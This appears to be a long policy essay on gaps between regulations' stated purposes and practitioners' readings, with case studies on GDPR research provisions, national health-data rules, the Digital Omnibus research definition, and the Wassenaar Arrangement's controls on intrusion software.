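# When a Regulation's Stated Purpose Diverges from How Practitioners Read It

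## How a rule passes from stated purpose to daily practice

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, makes it easier to use such data for scientific research than for most other purposes. *The GDPR is a new headache for social scientists* (Vassy and Dingwall, 2025) reports that some university data protection officers in France reject research projects because they have not understood the method, and some refuse to accept an audio recording as proof that an interviewee agreed to take part.

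The French case is part of a wider pattern in regulation. Lawmakers state a rule's purpose in a preamble, a purpose clause or an official announcement, and practitioners, the people who have to apply the rule, act on their own reading of what it requires. That reading can be stricter or looser than the stated purpose. Universities and landlords sometimes treat a permissive rule as a ban, and companies sometimes find wide latitude in a rule that lawmakers wrote to restrict them. Legislators are now writing safety rules for artificial intelligence, which AI developers and the organisations that use their systems will also have to interpret. Older regulations provide a longer record of how practitioners interpret rules.

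### From purpose clause to instruction

A rule usually passes through six stages: a statement of purpose, the binding text, exemptions, guidance from a regulator, enforcement, and the instructions that lawyers, ethics boards, consultants and data protection officers (together, compliance intermediaries) write for everybody else. The binding text, its exemptions and enforcement decisions have legal force. The other stages mostly explain the rule, although the people who receive the instructions rarely experience them that way.

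In EU law, a regulation's purpose appears mainly in recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the preamble, and sometimes also in an opening article. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) has both. Article 1 covers the protection of people's fundamental rights, but it also bars restrictions on the movement of personal data inside the Union "for reasons connected with the protection of natural persons". The word "protection" in the regulation's name therefore describes only half of its purpose. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, describes the GDPR in its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) as a framework that "enables and facilitates" such research.

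In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor GmbH v Hauptzollamt Hamburg-Jonas* (2005), the Court of Justice of the European Communities held that a regulation's preamble has "no binding legal force". Nobody can use it to depart from the articles, or to interpret them in a way clearly contrary to their wording. The case concerned cheese that a German company, Milch-Kontor, had exported to Yugoslavia in January 1990, collecting an export refund. Five years later the Hamburg customs office demanded the money back because the cheese was for processing. The German court that heard the appeal asked whether a recital in the preamble excluded such cheese, since the recital described the refund as calculated for products "intended for direct consumption". Under the ruling, the cheese could still qualify for the refund if it fitted one of the listed product codes.

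Recitals can still help where an article is open to more than one meaning, because the Court excluded only readings that clash with the article's wording. But a cautious lawyer would hesitate to rely on one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, applied the same ranking to research in *A Preliminary Opinion on data protection and scientific research* (2020). It said that Recital 33, on consent to whole areas of research, does not take precedence over the conditions for consent in the articles. Some of the GDPR's most favourable language on research therefore has less force than the articles, because it is in the recitals.

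The US Congress enacted the purpose of its export controls as law. The US Code's *Statement of policy* (2019) commits the government to use controls "only to the extent necessary" and only after full consideration of the effect on the American economy. That duty falls on officials but gives exporters no right to ship without a licence.

Practitioners who turn to the binding text may find that its structure conflicts with its purpose. Under Article 6 of the GDPR, processing personal data is lawful "only if" at least one of six grounds applies, among them consent, a task in the public interest, and the legitimate interests of the organisation. Article 9 first prohibits processing sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, and then lists exceptions. Because both articles permit processing only when a condition or exception applies, a lawyer who reads them in order could reasonably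 read them as a ban.

Exemptions, the provisions that take an activity out of a rule or lighten its duties, are as binding as the rest of the rule but harder to use than they look. Under the GDPR, the organisation that controls the data must be able to demonstrate its compliance, and the EDPS adds that any limitation of a fundamental right should be interpreted restrictively. Some exemptions also depend on further legislation. Researchers cannot make full use of the one for research on sensitive data unless an EU or national law supports it. In France, Vassy and Dingwall write, researchers who cannot obtain written consent for sensitive data may ask the national regulator, the CNIL, for an exemption, but applying is likely to delay the project by six months, a long time in a three-year grant, and by more if several research groups share the data.

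Guidance is a regulator's published view of what a rule means, and courts are usually free to disagree with it. It can come years after the rule takes effect. The EDPB first announced its research guidelines in 2021, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *EDPB Guidelines on Scientific Research* (2026). It adopted a draft on 15 April 2026, almost eight years after the GDPR began to apply, and invited comments until 25 June (EDPB, 2026). Universities had to decide on thousands of projects in the meantime.

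Guidance also mixes what regulators require with what they would like. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) tells universities that federal regulations do not require someone other than the investigator to decide that a study is exempt from ethics review. In the same answer, it recommends that universities not leave that decision to the investigator. Mistaking this recommendation for a requirement can have large effects, and a university lawyer could easily do so because HHS has the final say on exemptions. Companies can also mistake an order for advice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs most US export controls, may tell a single company that a particular shipment needs a licence. This is an order even when BIS gives it by word of mouth, with a written notice to follow within two working days.

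Authorities enforce a rule by investigating, refusing licences and imposing fines. Under the GDPR, fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A fine applies only to the organisation that receives it, but others in the trade also draw conclusions from it, and the maximum is much easier to remember than the pattern of actual penalties.

Most people subject to a rule never read it. They read a form, policy or email from a compliance intermediary, and their organisation treats that as settling the matter, whatever its legal standing. How the rule is applied therefore depends heavily on who the intermediaries are. In *Post-GDPR survey of data protection officers in research and non-research institutions*, Mladinić, Puljak and Koporc (2021) surveyed officers in Croatia and found that most had little or no experience of data protection when they took the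 post, and that they lacked sufficient knowledge of its basic concepts. The survey covers one country, three years into the law, and the officers may have learned a lot since. Vassy and Dingwall describe French officers as often legally trained, unfamiliar with social science, and working in understaffed offices with rapid turnover. They are researchers subject to such review, writing in an opinion article that doesn't count refused projects. They also report that French ethics committees often want the officer's clearance before they will look at a project, and sometimes add requirements if they think the officer was too lenient. Reviewers in such a chain can add conditions but rarely have a reason to remove them.

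### Where a reading can end up

Measured against the stated purpose, a practitioner's reading can come out in four ways:

- An enabling rule read as restrictive: French data protection officers refuse research that the GDPR's drafters meant to ease.
- A narrow rule read as broad: a Viennese landlord decides that the GDPR obliges it to take tenants' names off their doorbells.
- A restrictive rule met in letter only: a foreign company under US export restrictions buys through a subsidiary that the restrictions do not name.
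- A reading that matches the purpose: advisers in the UK, whose law closely resembles the GDPR, point researchers towards the exemptions.

Refusing lawful research and stripping doorbells are both over-compliance, because the practitioner restricts an activity more than the binding text requires. Under-compliance means restricting it less than the text requires, which breaks the rule. Compliance with the letter only is harder to classify, because the practitioner meets the binding text while defeating its purpose.

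The subsidiary example comes from the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign parties that exporters may not supply without a licence. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year*, by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, describes a loophole that foreign companies used to avoid the restrictions. BIS moved to close it on 29 September 2025 with a rule that extended the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed ones. Within weeks, after trade negotiations with China, BIS (2025) suspended the rule for a year from 10 November. During the suspension, a sale to a majority-owned subsidiary could again comply with the text of the restrictions, unless BIS judged the subsidiary to be a front and notified the seller that it needed a licence.

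Some conduct only appears to comply with a rule's wording. A website that hides its content until the visitor clicks "Accept cookies" seems to have obtained consent. The EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026) treats that consent as invalid because the visitor had no genuine choice. The practice fails under the binding text itself, since Article 4 of the GDPR defines consent as "freely given". Where lawmakers write the purpose into the articles in this way, they leave less room for obeying the words but not the purpose.

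### A test for misreading

None of these outcomes proves by itself that anybody has misread anything. A practitioner may understand a rule perfectly and dislike the result, or may go beyond it on purpose to be safe. Four questions help to separate the cases:

1. What is the wording of the binding text?
2. What have courts or regulators held it to mean?
3. What conduct have authorities actually punished?
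4. What did the reader stand to lose, by acting and by refusing to act?

A reading that contradicts both the wording and the official interpretation is a misreading, unless the record of punishments supports it. If authorities have fined people for conduct the wording seems to allow, a cautious reader who knows this has understood the law as it operates. When the wording, the official interpretation and the punishments all count against a reading, the stakes explain why someone still holds on to it. A compliance officer who would be held responsible for a wrong approval, and who loses nothing by refusing, may know exactly what the rule allows and still refuse requests well within it.

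In 2018 a tenant complained to Wiener Wohnen, which manages Vienna's municipal housing, that the doorbell carried the tenant's name. Wiener Wohnen announced that it would replace the names with flat numbers in all its blocks by the end of the year. *FAQs zum Thema „Namensschilder bei Klingelanlagen und Datenschutz“*, from the Austrian property association ÖVI, explains that this decision rested on the legal view of one city department and bound no other landlord. Similar plans soon appeared in Germany anyway, and the Bavarian data protection authority, the Bayerisches Landesamt für Datenschutzaufsicht, felt obliged to respond in *Klingelschild und Datenschutz* (2018).

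The Bavarian regulator pointed out in a press release that the GDPR covers automated processing and records in a filing system, and that putting up a nameplate is not automated processing. It added that even if someone stretched the law to cover nameplates, the ground of legitimate interests would as a rule make them lawful. People were claiming that one tenant's complaint would bring the landlord a €20 million fine. Thomas Kranig, the regulator's president, called that legally out of the question and spoke of scaremongering. A landlord who removes the names loses almost nothing, because the trouble falls on postal workers, ambulance crews and visitors. The press release is not a court ruling and has no force in Vienna, but the same regulation applies there, and the argument from its wording is hard to fault.

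The French refusals are harder to judge. The GDPR does impose several of the duties that Vassy and Dingwall object to. Researchers must specify a purpose, limit how long they keep the data and tell participants who is responsible for it. An officer who insists on these duties has read the law correctly, though the researchers dislike the result. Insisting on a signature is harder to justify, because the EDPB accepts a clear spoken "yes" on the telephone even where the law demands explicit consent, provided that the organisation can prove it, as it can with a recording. French officers are also responsible for compliance with domestic law, however, so the GDPR alone does not settle whether they are wrong to require a signature.

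The test's answers can go out of date. A refusal that was a fair guess in 2019 may be a misreading once regulators have published their view. An absence of fines is also weak evidence that conduct is safe, since the authority may never have looked into it.

### Three regimes

The GDPR leaves judgement largely to the organisation, US export controls put much of it in government lists and licences, and the US rules on research ethics leave it to local committees.

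The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. It covers nearly any use of information relating to an identifiable person by organisations established in the EU, and by organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. A supervisory authority in each member state enforces it. Practice varies partly because national law sets some of the rules for research. *Enablers and barriers to the secondary use of health data in Europe* (2022) attributes difficulties in sharing health data to differing interpretations between countries and between institutions in the same country, and finds that the GDPR itself does not prohibit sharing for scientific purposes. In 2020 the European Data Protection Supervisor noted that some people called the GDPR a barrier to research, others thought it had little impact, and others saw it as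 a loophole for undermining people's rights.

US export controls rest on the Export Controls Act of 2018, which BIS carries out through the Export Administration Regulations. Exporters need a licence for certain goods, software and technology, depending on the item, destination and recipient. Officials may add a foreign party to the Entity List when they have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it acts against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS describes the list as public notice that certain exports to these parties require a licence and that licence exceptions are limited. A listing is therefore formally a licence requirement rather than a ban. The regulations also exempt some releases of technology and software for work on technical standards.

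The Common Rule is the shared policy of US federal agencies on research with human subjects. An institutional review board (IRB), a committee at the researcher's own institution, reviews studies before they start, but certain categories of low-risk research are exempt. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has final authority over whether a study it conducts or supports is exempt. Its guidance on the rule before the 2018 revision gave institutions considerable freedom. A university could let an investigator fill in a yes-or-no checklist, file it and begin the study at once, before anyone reviewed the form.

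Four competing explanations for the gap between purpose and practice place the problem at different stages. The first is that intermediaries read the text too cautiously and add restrictions it does not require. The second is that drafters wrote the text too broadly, so practitioners who read it accurately apply it to things the drafters meant to leave alone. The third is that the standard is unclear and the penalties are heavy, so practitioners reasonably avoid even conduct that might be allowed. The fourth is that organisations create the rule's meaning through their own practices, which courts and regulators come to accept.

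## The view that readers are too cautious: European data protection law and research

European regulators tend to attribute the gap between the GDPR's purpose and practice to its readers. In their view, the drafters set out to help research and gave researchers concessions that few other users of personal data get, but universities, hospitals and their data protection officers leave much of this flexibility unused. When the EDPB presented its draft guidelines on research in April 2026, its chair, Anu Talus, spoke of "helping researchers to navigate the GDPR", which suggests that the flexibility was already there. Whether the regulators are right depends on how generous the concessions are and whether a careful reader could have known this at the time.

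### What the GDPR gives researchers

The GDPR replaced the Data Protection Directive of 1995. A directive requires each member state to achieve a set result through its own law, whereas a regulation applies directly to the organisations it covers. The Directive already contained several of the GDPR's research provisions in some form, as tasks for national governments.

Reuse of data is the best example. An organisation that collected data for one purpose normally has to apply a test in Article 6(4) before using them for another. It weighs the link between the two purposes, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive they are, the consequences for the people concerned and the safeguards. Article 5(1)(b), however, treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose. *Scientific research* (2026), an EDPB factsheet for institutions, gives the example of a private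 institute that gathered social media posts to study a written dialect and later wants to use them for research on a spelling app for that dialect. The institute can skip the test, but it still needs safeguards and a lawful ground, which can often be the original one.

The Directive contained nearly the same presumption, but only if the member state provided appropriate safeguards. Under the GDPR the researcher's own institution provides them, so the presumption no longer depends on national legislation. The rules on storage changed in the same way. Organisations must normally delete or anonymise personal data once it has served its purpose, but Article 5(1)(e) allows longer storage for research, and the EDPB accepts that an institution may keep data for new projects that grow out of the first results. The Directive also left the safeguards for such storage to governments.

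The GDPR's treatment of consent is more mixed. The Directive required consent to be specific and unambiguous. The GDPR kept both requirements and added that people must give consent through a statement or another clear action. But Recital 33 softens the specificity requirement for research. Because researchers often cannot state the full purpose when they collect data, people may consent to "certain areas of scientific research" instead. The Directive had no such passage. The EDPB gives the example of a network of university hospitals building a shared database from treatment records, with patients' identities replaced by codes. Under this broad consent, patients agree to research across a stated range of medical disciplines before anybody knows what the projects will be. As safeguards, an ethics committee reviews each project, researchers accept strict terms of use, and the consent expires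 after five years. A project can also use dynamic consent, which means asking people again as each new study takes shape.

A researcher handling ordinary personal data may not need consent. The EDPB accepts research, commercial or not, as a possible legitimate interest, and says that this interest can often carry significant weight when the organisation balances it against the individual's. The Directive offered the same ground, but under the GDPR public authorities can no longer rely on it for their official tasks. A university that national law treats as a public authority has to rely instead on a public-interest task laid down in EU or national law. For sensitive data, Article 9(2)(j) of the GDPR explicitly provides for research, subject to the supporting legislation that it requires. The Directive's articles let governments create exemptions for reasons of substantial public interest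 but did not name research.

The limits on erasure and objection are exceptions to rights that the GDPR itself enlarged. Under the Directive, people could demand the deletion of data that an organisation was handling unlawfully, for instance because the data were inaccurate. The GDPR added further grounds, such as the withdrawal of consent, but lets researchers refuse if deletion would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB describes an institute that studies the history of an open-source program through a tamper-evident record of every developer's contributions. A developer who has since changed their first name asks the institute to delete the old one. The institute may refuse, because altering the record would damage the history it is studying. Under the Directive, a person who objected to the use of their data had to show compelling grounds. Under the GDPR, the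 organisation has to show them instead, but a research institution may reject an objection if it needs the data for a public-interest task. The EDPB tells institutions to interpret both exceptions narrowly and case by case.

Article 89 makes all of this conditional on safeguards. A project that can use anonymous data must do so, and one that cannot should separate names from data where possible. The EDPB lists further measures that an institution may need, such as ethical oversight, secure computing environments and confidentiality agreements.

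The regulators' description is therefore fair for reuse, storage and sensitive data. It is weaker for erasure and objection, where the research exceptions mostly undo restrictions that the GDPR itself introduced. Scientists who remember the Directive are right that the new law is stricter in places.

### What a careful reader would have found in 2020

Between 2018 and 2026, data protection officers had little official guidance on these provisions, and what existed tended to be cautious.

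The European Data Protection Supervisor's opinion of January 2020 was the fullest treatment. It rejected the idea that the presumption on reuse was a general authorisation to reuse data in all cases. It advised organisations still to consider the Article 6(4) test before reusing data for research, particularly when they had collected the data for very different purposes. The EDPB now says they can skip that test. On consent, the EDPB's guidelines of May 2020 allowed researchers to describe a purpose in more general terms, but for sensitive data they called for a stricter interpretation of Recital 33 and a high degree of scrutiny. In the 2026 draft, consent to research on sensitive data "can be broad or dynamic".

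An officer who in 2021 required a compatibility test for old survey data and objected to broad consent for a health database was thus following the published advice of European regulators. That advice was not binding, the Supervisor had labelled its opinion preliminary, and the wording of Article 5 favoured the researcher. On consent, however, the officer could rely on the Court of Justice, which had held that a regulation's articles take precedence over its recitals. Article 4's requirement of specific consent therefore outranked the looser wording of Recital 33. It seems wrong to call this a misreading, though a refusal on the same grounds would be harder to defend today.

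More permissive advice arrived only with the long-promised draft guidelines of April 2026. By then, according to DLA Piper, companies in the life sciences had long seen data protection as a constraint. The draft's main addition is a way to decide whether a project is scientific research at all, since only genuine research earns the concessions. The EDPB asks organisations to look at six factors:

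1. The project follows a methodical and systematic approach, with a hypothesis or, for exploratory work, a stated objective.
2. It keeps to the ethical standards of its field, including consent to take part and some form of oversight.
3. Its results are verifiable and open to criticism, and the team shares them or will do so, with allowance for trade secrets.
4. The team is independent, free to choose its questions and to publish, and includes or answers to people with scientific qualifications.
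5. It aims to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing, though it may also pursue profit.
6. It has the potential to contribute to scientific knowledge or to apply existing knowledge in new ways.

A project that meets all six can be presumed to be research. One that meets only some can still qualify if the organisation justifies its claim that the project is research and can demonstrate it. The board's examples are fairly generous. A drug company's clinical trial qualifies even though the company hopes to sell the drug. So does a start-up's study of bias in generative AI, carried out with a university under ethical review and published in a peer-reviewed paper. The concessions also cover supporting work, such as finding possible participants or cleaning and labelling data, if that work has a clear research objective.

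Whether the guidelines loosen practice will depend on how intermediaries use them. In its factsheet, the EDPB presents the factors as a checklist and tells institutions to document formally how each project meets the six. An ethics office could easily turn that into a form with six compulsory boxes, although under the draft a project missing some factors may still qualify. The factsheet, published in June 2026, directs readers to the consultation version of the guidelines, and the board does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

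Some critics say the regulators themselves are too cautious. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary published on the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market, which is often sceptical of regulation, blames the regulators' "maximalist readings" for making reform of the GDPR necessary. The 2020 advice on reuse partly supports this criticism, because the Supervisor asked for more than Article 5 seems to require, but the 2026 draft is evidence against it.

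### When the strict reading is the correct one

National law can make a cautious reading of the GDPR accurate, as it did in Ireland. Article 9(4) of the GDPR lets member states add conditions for genetic, biometric and health data. In August 2018 the Irish government issued the Health Research Regulations, which list safeguards that anyone doing health research must have in place, including the explicit consent of the person whose data the researcher will use. This requirement is separate from the GDPR's lawful grounds, so even a hospital that could rely on the public interest under the GDPR had to obtain consent. A researcher who could not obtain it could apply to a new body, the Health Research Consent Declaration Committee. The committee could lift the requirement if the public interest in the research significantly outweighed the public interest in asking for consent.

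A hospital doctor might want to review ten years of patient charts to find out which of two treatments led to fewer readmissions. Under the GDPR's articles, this research is compatible with the purpose for which the hospital collected the data, and explicit consent is only one of several possible legal grounds for using health data. Under the Irish rules of 2018, however, the doctor had to trace the patients and ask for their consent, or persuade the committee. Some patients would have moved away, and others might not have answered. An officer who held up the project until the doctor had done one or the other was reading the law correctly, so better training for officers would not have prevented the delay.

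In January 2021 the government amended the regulations to allow a hospital's own staff to carry out low-risk reviews of existing charts without explicit consent, if a research ethics committee approved. The amendment also allowed staff to look through records to find patients eligible for a study. The government was in effect admitting that the original text had restricted research its drafters had little reason to stop.

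Germany chose a different default. Section 27 of its Federal Data Protection Act permits research on sensitive data without consent when the data are necessary for the research and the researcher's interests substantially outweigh those of the individual. The rules also vary within Germany, because the federal states have separate laws for their own universities and hospitals. A consortium with an Irish and a German partner faces opposite defaults under the same EU regulation, and a coordinator who wants a single protocol will probably write it to meet the stricter one. The German partner then over-complies by using a consent procedure that German law does not require, although nobody in the consortium has misread the rules.

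The EDPB's draft guidelines cannot resolve this. The EDPB says that the GDPR leaves "ample room" for national law on research, and the guidelines do not cover how those laws apply. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2026), a think tank with business backing, welcomed the guidelines in its consultation response but also pointed to "persistent fragmentation in national interpretation". In April 2026 the presidency of the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate legislation, proposed that national regulators stop issuing guidelines on matters the EDPB has already covered (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, explanatory note to delegations, 2026). This would reduce conflicting guidance but would not change conflicting statutes, such as the Irish and German ones.

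### How much research the caution has cost

The evidence of lost research is weaker than the complaints suggest. Neither Vassy and Dingwall's account of French refusals nor the Croatian survey of data protection officers reports how many projects were lost.

Some research stoppages are documented, but the best known concerns a different part of the GDPR. In November 2019 the journal *Science* reported that Finland's National Institute for Health and Welfare had stopped sending data to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for a long-running joint study of type 2 diabetes genetics. The NIH could not give the guarantees that the Finnish institute believed the GDPR required. Francis Collins, then NIH director and a researcher on the study, told the journal that progress had slowed to a crawl. In 2021 three federations of European academies, ALLEA, EASAC and FEAM, estimated that the GDPR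 had affected more than 5,000 joint projects between the NIH and European partners in 2019 alone. "Affected" could mean anything from an extra contract to a cancelled study, so the figure is a poor measure of how much research stopped.

Both the Finnish case and the estimate involve sending data outside Europe, which the GDPR covers in a separate chapter with strict conditions. The concessions on reuse, storage and consent do not relax those conditions. A Finnish official who refused to send the data may have been right about the law. If so, the problem came from the regulation's text, or from the mismatch between European rules and the commitments that an American government agency could sign.

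*Enablers and barriers to the secondary use of health data in Europe* found that institutions in the same country interpreted the law differently, which gives the regulators' view more support. If two hospitals under the same national law reach different answers, the law cannot explain both, and at least one hospital is stricter or looser than it needs to be. The study does not show which. The stricter hospital might have misunderstood the law, or it might have understood it and preferred to be safe, as the argument about rational caution would predict. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need records of refused projects, with the officers' reasons, from institutions under the same law. Comparing these records would also be the best way to check whether the 2026 guidelines change anything.

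### Companies that call their work research

Regulators also worry that practitioners will read the research provisions more loosely than their purpose warrants. An organisation whose work counts as "scientific research" can reuse data without the compatibility test, keep them longer and refuse some requests for erasure. Under Recital 159, the term should be interpreted broadly and includes technological development and privately funded work. A company could therefore collect data to run a service, then claim these concessions for product development by calling it research.

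The Supervisor's 2020 opinion tried to limit the research regime to projects that follow the methodological and ethical standards of their field, including informed consent, accountability and oversight, and that aim to add to society's collective knowledge and wellbeing "as opposed to serving primarily one or several private interests". The EDPB's draft is somewhat more lenient towards companies, since it allows a commercial aim alongside the public one, but it excludes obvious abuses. In its example, a retailer analyses its online customers' purchases and visits to plan its marketing. The draft does not count this as scientific research, because the retailer shares no results, its own marketing staff do the work, and nobody outside reviews it.

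Most of the difficult cases fall between that retailer and the AI start-up with a university partner. A company that studied bias in its own model, kept the findings to itself and let its product managers choose the questions would not meet the factors on openness and independence, so it would have to explain why the work still counted as research. The draft does not exclude such work outright, and two supervisory authorities could easily disagree about it.

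The European Commission is now trying to settle the matter in the binding text. On 19 November 2025 it published the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to EU digital law. According to the Irish law firm William Fry's *Insights From The EU Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), several of its GDPR amendments are meant to reduce barriers to innovation. The proposed Article 4(38) would define scientific research in the GDPR's articles for the first time. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, points out that no EU law currently defines research in its operative provisions, and expects the GDPR definition to influence copyright law and other legislation.

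The Commission's definition is a little circular, since it begins with "any research which can also support innovation". The work must contribute to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in novel ways, aim at society's knowledge and wellbeing, and meet the ethical standards of its area. It may also serve a commercial interest. Unlike the EDPB's six factors, the definition does not require independence, a systematic method, or results that others can check, so a company's internal development project would satisfy it much more easily. Oddly, the definition is stricter than the EDPB's factors in one respect. The EDPB asks for the *potential* to contribute to knowledge, while the Commission's text would require the work to actually contribute or to apply knowledge in a novel way. A team that repeats an old experiment and gets the old result might struggle to show either.

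Science Europe, an association of research funders and research organisations, has objected on related grounds. Its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus*, dated 27 November 2026, calls for a definition of research that is based on the nature and methods of the activity, regardless of its expected use, and that covers basic, exploratory and reproducibility research.

Member states first deleted the definition. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026). The presidency then brought a definition back in a note dated 17 April, two days after the EDPB adopted its draft guidelines. The Council of the EU's new version rests partly on those guidelines and adds the missing elements of autonomy and independence, a systematic method, transparency and verifiable results. Public consultation on the guidelines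 had barely begun, so text from an unfinished, non-binding document was already on its way into a statute. The presidency also restored a cross-reference to make clear that research needs no extra compatibility test. Legislators would hardly need to repeat this if Article 5 were as plain as the regulators' account requires.

In the same note, the Council of the EU's presidency sided with the regulators on AI. The Commission had proposed a new article on legitimate interest as a ground for developing and operating AI systems. The presidency recommended dropping it, partly because data protection authorities had already confirmed that developers could rely on that ground, so a new provision would add no certainty. This reasoning assumes that developers read and trust what authorities publish, and the experience of researchers gives reason to doubt that.

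The European Parliament is more divided. Wyber reports that its two lead negotiators left the Commission's definition largely in place in their joint draft of June 2026, then each proposed a different one. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), follows the OECD's template for research and development. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, drops the sentence on commercial interest and confines research to autonomous work in the public interest. Another member, Axel Voss, would judge research by its purpose, method and contribution to knowledge, regardless of who carries it out. Some members want no definition because they think it would become a basis for lighter duties.

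Several amendments would confirm that developing, training and testing AI systems can count as research where the general conditions hold. Others, from the far left and the far right, would exclude the development and training of AI altogether. Wyber, who represents a group that campaigns for researchers, universities and libraries, argues that an exclusion would conflict with the Commission's efforts to recruit AI scientists to Europe. Wyber also thinks that without a definition, researchers would stay as uncertain as they are now, because each dispute over the boundary would go to a regulator or a court. That argument is sound as far as it goes, but a definition that included product development would lighten the duties of many companies whose work has little to do with the science that the drafters of 2016 had in mind. The drawbacks of a definition therefore depend heavily on which version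 is adopted.

The privacy group noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments to the parts of the package on the GDPR and electronic privacy (*Ranking*). The member states settled their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and it keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Negotiations between the institutions can begin once Parliament has a position too, but in December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported that Parliament had paused its talks because its largest group, the EPP, was split (*Digital Omnibus*). The text of the GDPR's provisions on research has therefore not changed since 2018.

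## The view that the text is too broad: export controls on intrusion software

Ireland's health research rules delayed hospital studies because the text itself demanded too much, and the government had to amend it. Export controls on hacking tools followed a similar course on a larger scale. In December 2013 a group of governments agreed to restrict sales of surveillance software to keep it from regimes that persecute dissidents. Security researchers concluded that the agreed wording covered much of their own work, and they complained until the governments changed it in 2017.

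The governments belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of states (41 at the time) that keeps common lists of weapons and of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Members change the lists by consensus each December, and each member writes the changes into its own law. Exporters can still sell listed items, but they need a licence.

The 2013 additions followed the Arab uprisings of 2011, when archives from fallen regimes showed that Western companies had sold them surveillance equipment. *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015), by the campaign group Privacy International, describes two entries. France backed one on systems that monitor whole internet networks, after a French company supplied such a system to Muammar Gaddafi's government. This entry caused little dispute, because a product has to perform every function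 on a long list to qualify, and BIS expected only five or six systems to do so. The dispute was over the other entry, on which the UK led the work and which was aimed at spyware such as FinFisher. Customers had allegedly used FinFisher against 77 computers in Bahrain, including those of human rights lawyers and activists.

### What the 2013 text covered

The negotiators defined "intrusion software" by two features. It must be "specially designed or modified" either to hide from monitoring software or to defeat the "protective countermeasures" on a computer or other networked device. It must also either extract or alter data, or perform the "modification of the standard execution path of a program or process" so that the machine runs instructions from outside. A note excluded debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, and hypervisors, which run several operating systems on one machine.

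The negotiators then listed the equipment and software specially designed for the "generation, operation or delivery" of intrusion software, or for "communication with" it, but not intrusion software itself. They also listed the technology for developing intrusion software, which in export law mostly means technical information. UK officials told Privacy International that they had chosen this structure to protect research, because a control on the malware itself would have stopped researchers from sending each other samples. General notes to the lists also exempted information in the public domain and basic scientific research.

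### How defensive work fell inside the definition

Bratus, Capelis and colleagues argued in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* (2014) that this structure did not protect research, because security work depends on the tools and explanations the negotiators had listed.

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually proves that it matters by writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the computer do something its makers did not intend. A harmless demonstration might open the Windows calculator. On a modern computer, the exploit often has to get past protections such as address space layout randomisation, which makes it hard to predict where a program's parts sit in memory. Such an exploit is intrusion software because it defeats a countermeasure, changes the execution path and runs instructions from outside. The researcher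 can still export the exploit freely, but the control list included programs that "generate" intrusion software and technology for its development, such as an explanation of how to build these exploits.

Several kinds of defensive work depend on these two things. Bratus and colleagues cite automatic exploit generation, in which a program looks for bugs and builds working exploits for the dangerous ones, so that developers know which to fix first. Companies also hire penetration testers to attack their own networks with toolkits that deliver exploits. Antivirus firms run captured malware in a sandbox, a sealed environment where they can watch what it does. Bratus (2015) pointed out in a later comment to BIS that a sandbox is a system specially designed to communicate with intrusion software.

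Some of the examples from 2014 are weaker. Detours is a Microsoft library that intercepts functions in running programs. Developers use it for patching and debugging, and malware authors use it too. Bratus and colleagues say that it "squarely fits" the definition because it changes execution paths. However, the definition also requires that the software be "specially designed" to evade monitoring or defeat a protection, which is not Detours' purpose. They reply that "defeat" has no clear limit, since anyone who patches a running program must first find the parts that randomisation has hidden, and so in a sense defeats the randomisation. A lawyer could accept that reading or reject it by pointing to the words "specially designed".

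Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning software that sends data out of a computer without informed permission from its user or administrator. Spyware is useless without this ability, and most security tools do not need it. The proposal shows that the drafters could have described their target more directly. But it also risked being too broad, and Bratus and colleagues had to explain at some length why online shops, advertisers and phone apps would fall outside it.

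### The American proposal and its FAQ

The United States was slower than other members to put the 2013 entries into law. BIS did not have to consult anybody, because the rule concerned foreign affairs, but it did not know what effect the rule would have. So on 20 May 2015 it published a draft for comment, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015).

The draft was stricter than the Wassenaar text. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no licence exceptions. BIS said the entries covered penetration testing products, and that the controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers and network-capable devices". By default, it would have denied licences for anything with "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit is software that hides deep inside an operating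 system, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the manufacturer does not yet know about. BIS expected to issue broad licences to some types of customer, but it did not commit to doing so, and exporters would have had to apply first.

The word "proprietary" was a particular problem. Published research was exempt, but researchers who find a flaw normally keep it confidential until the manufacturer has fixed it. They could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing before the fix, but that would have told attackers about the flaw. Bratus, who taught at Dartmouth College, had studied devices for the electricity grid under a confidentiality agreement, and many of the graduate students in the group were foreign nationals. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States.

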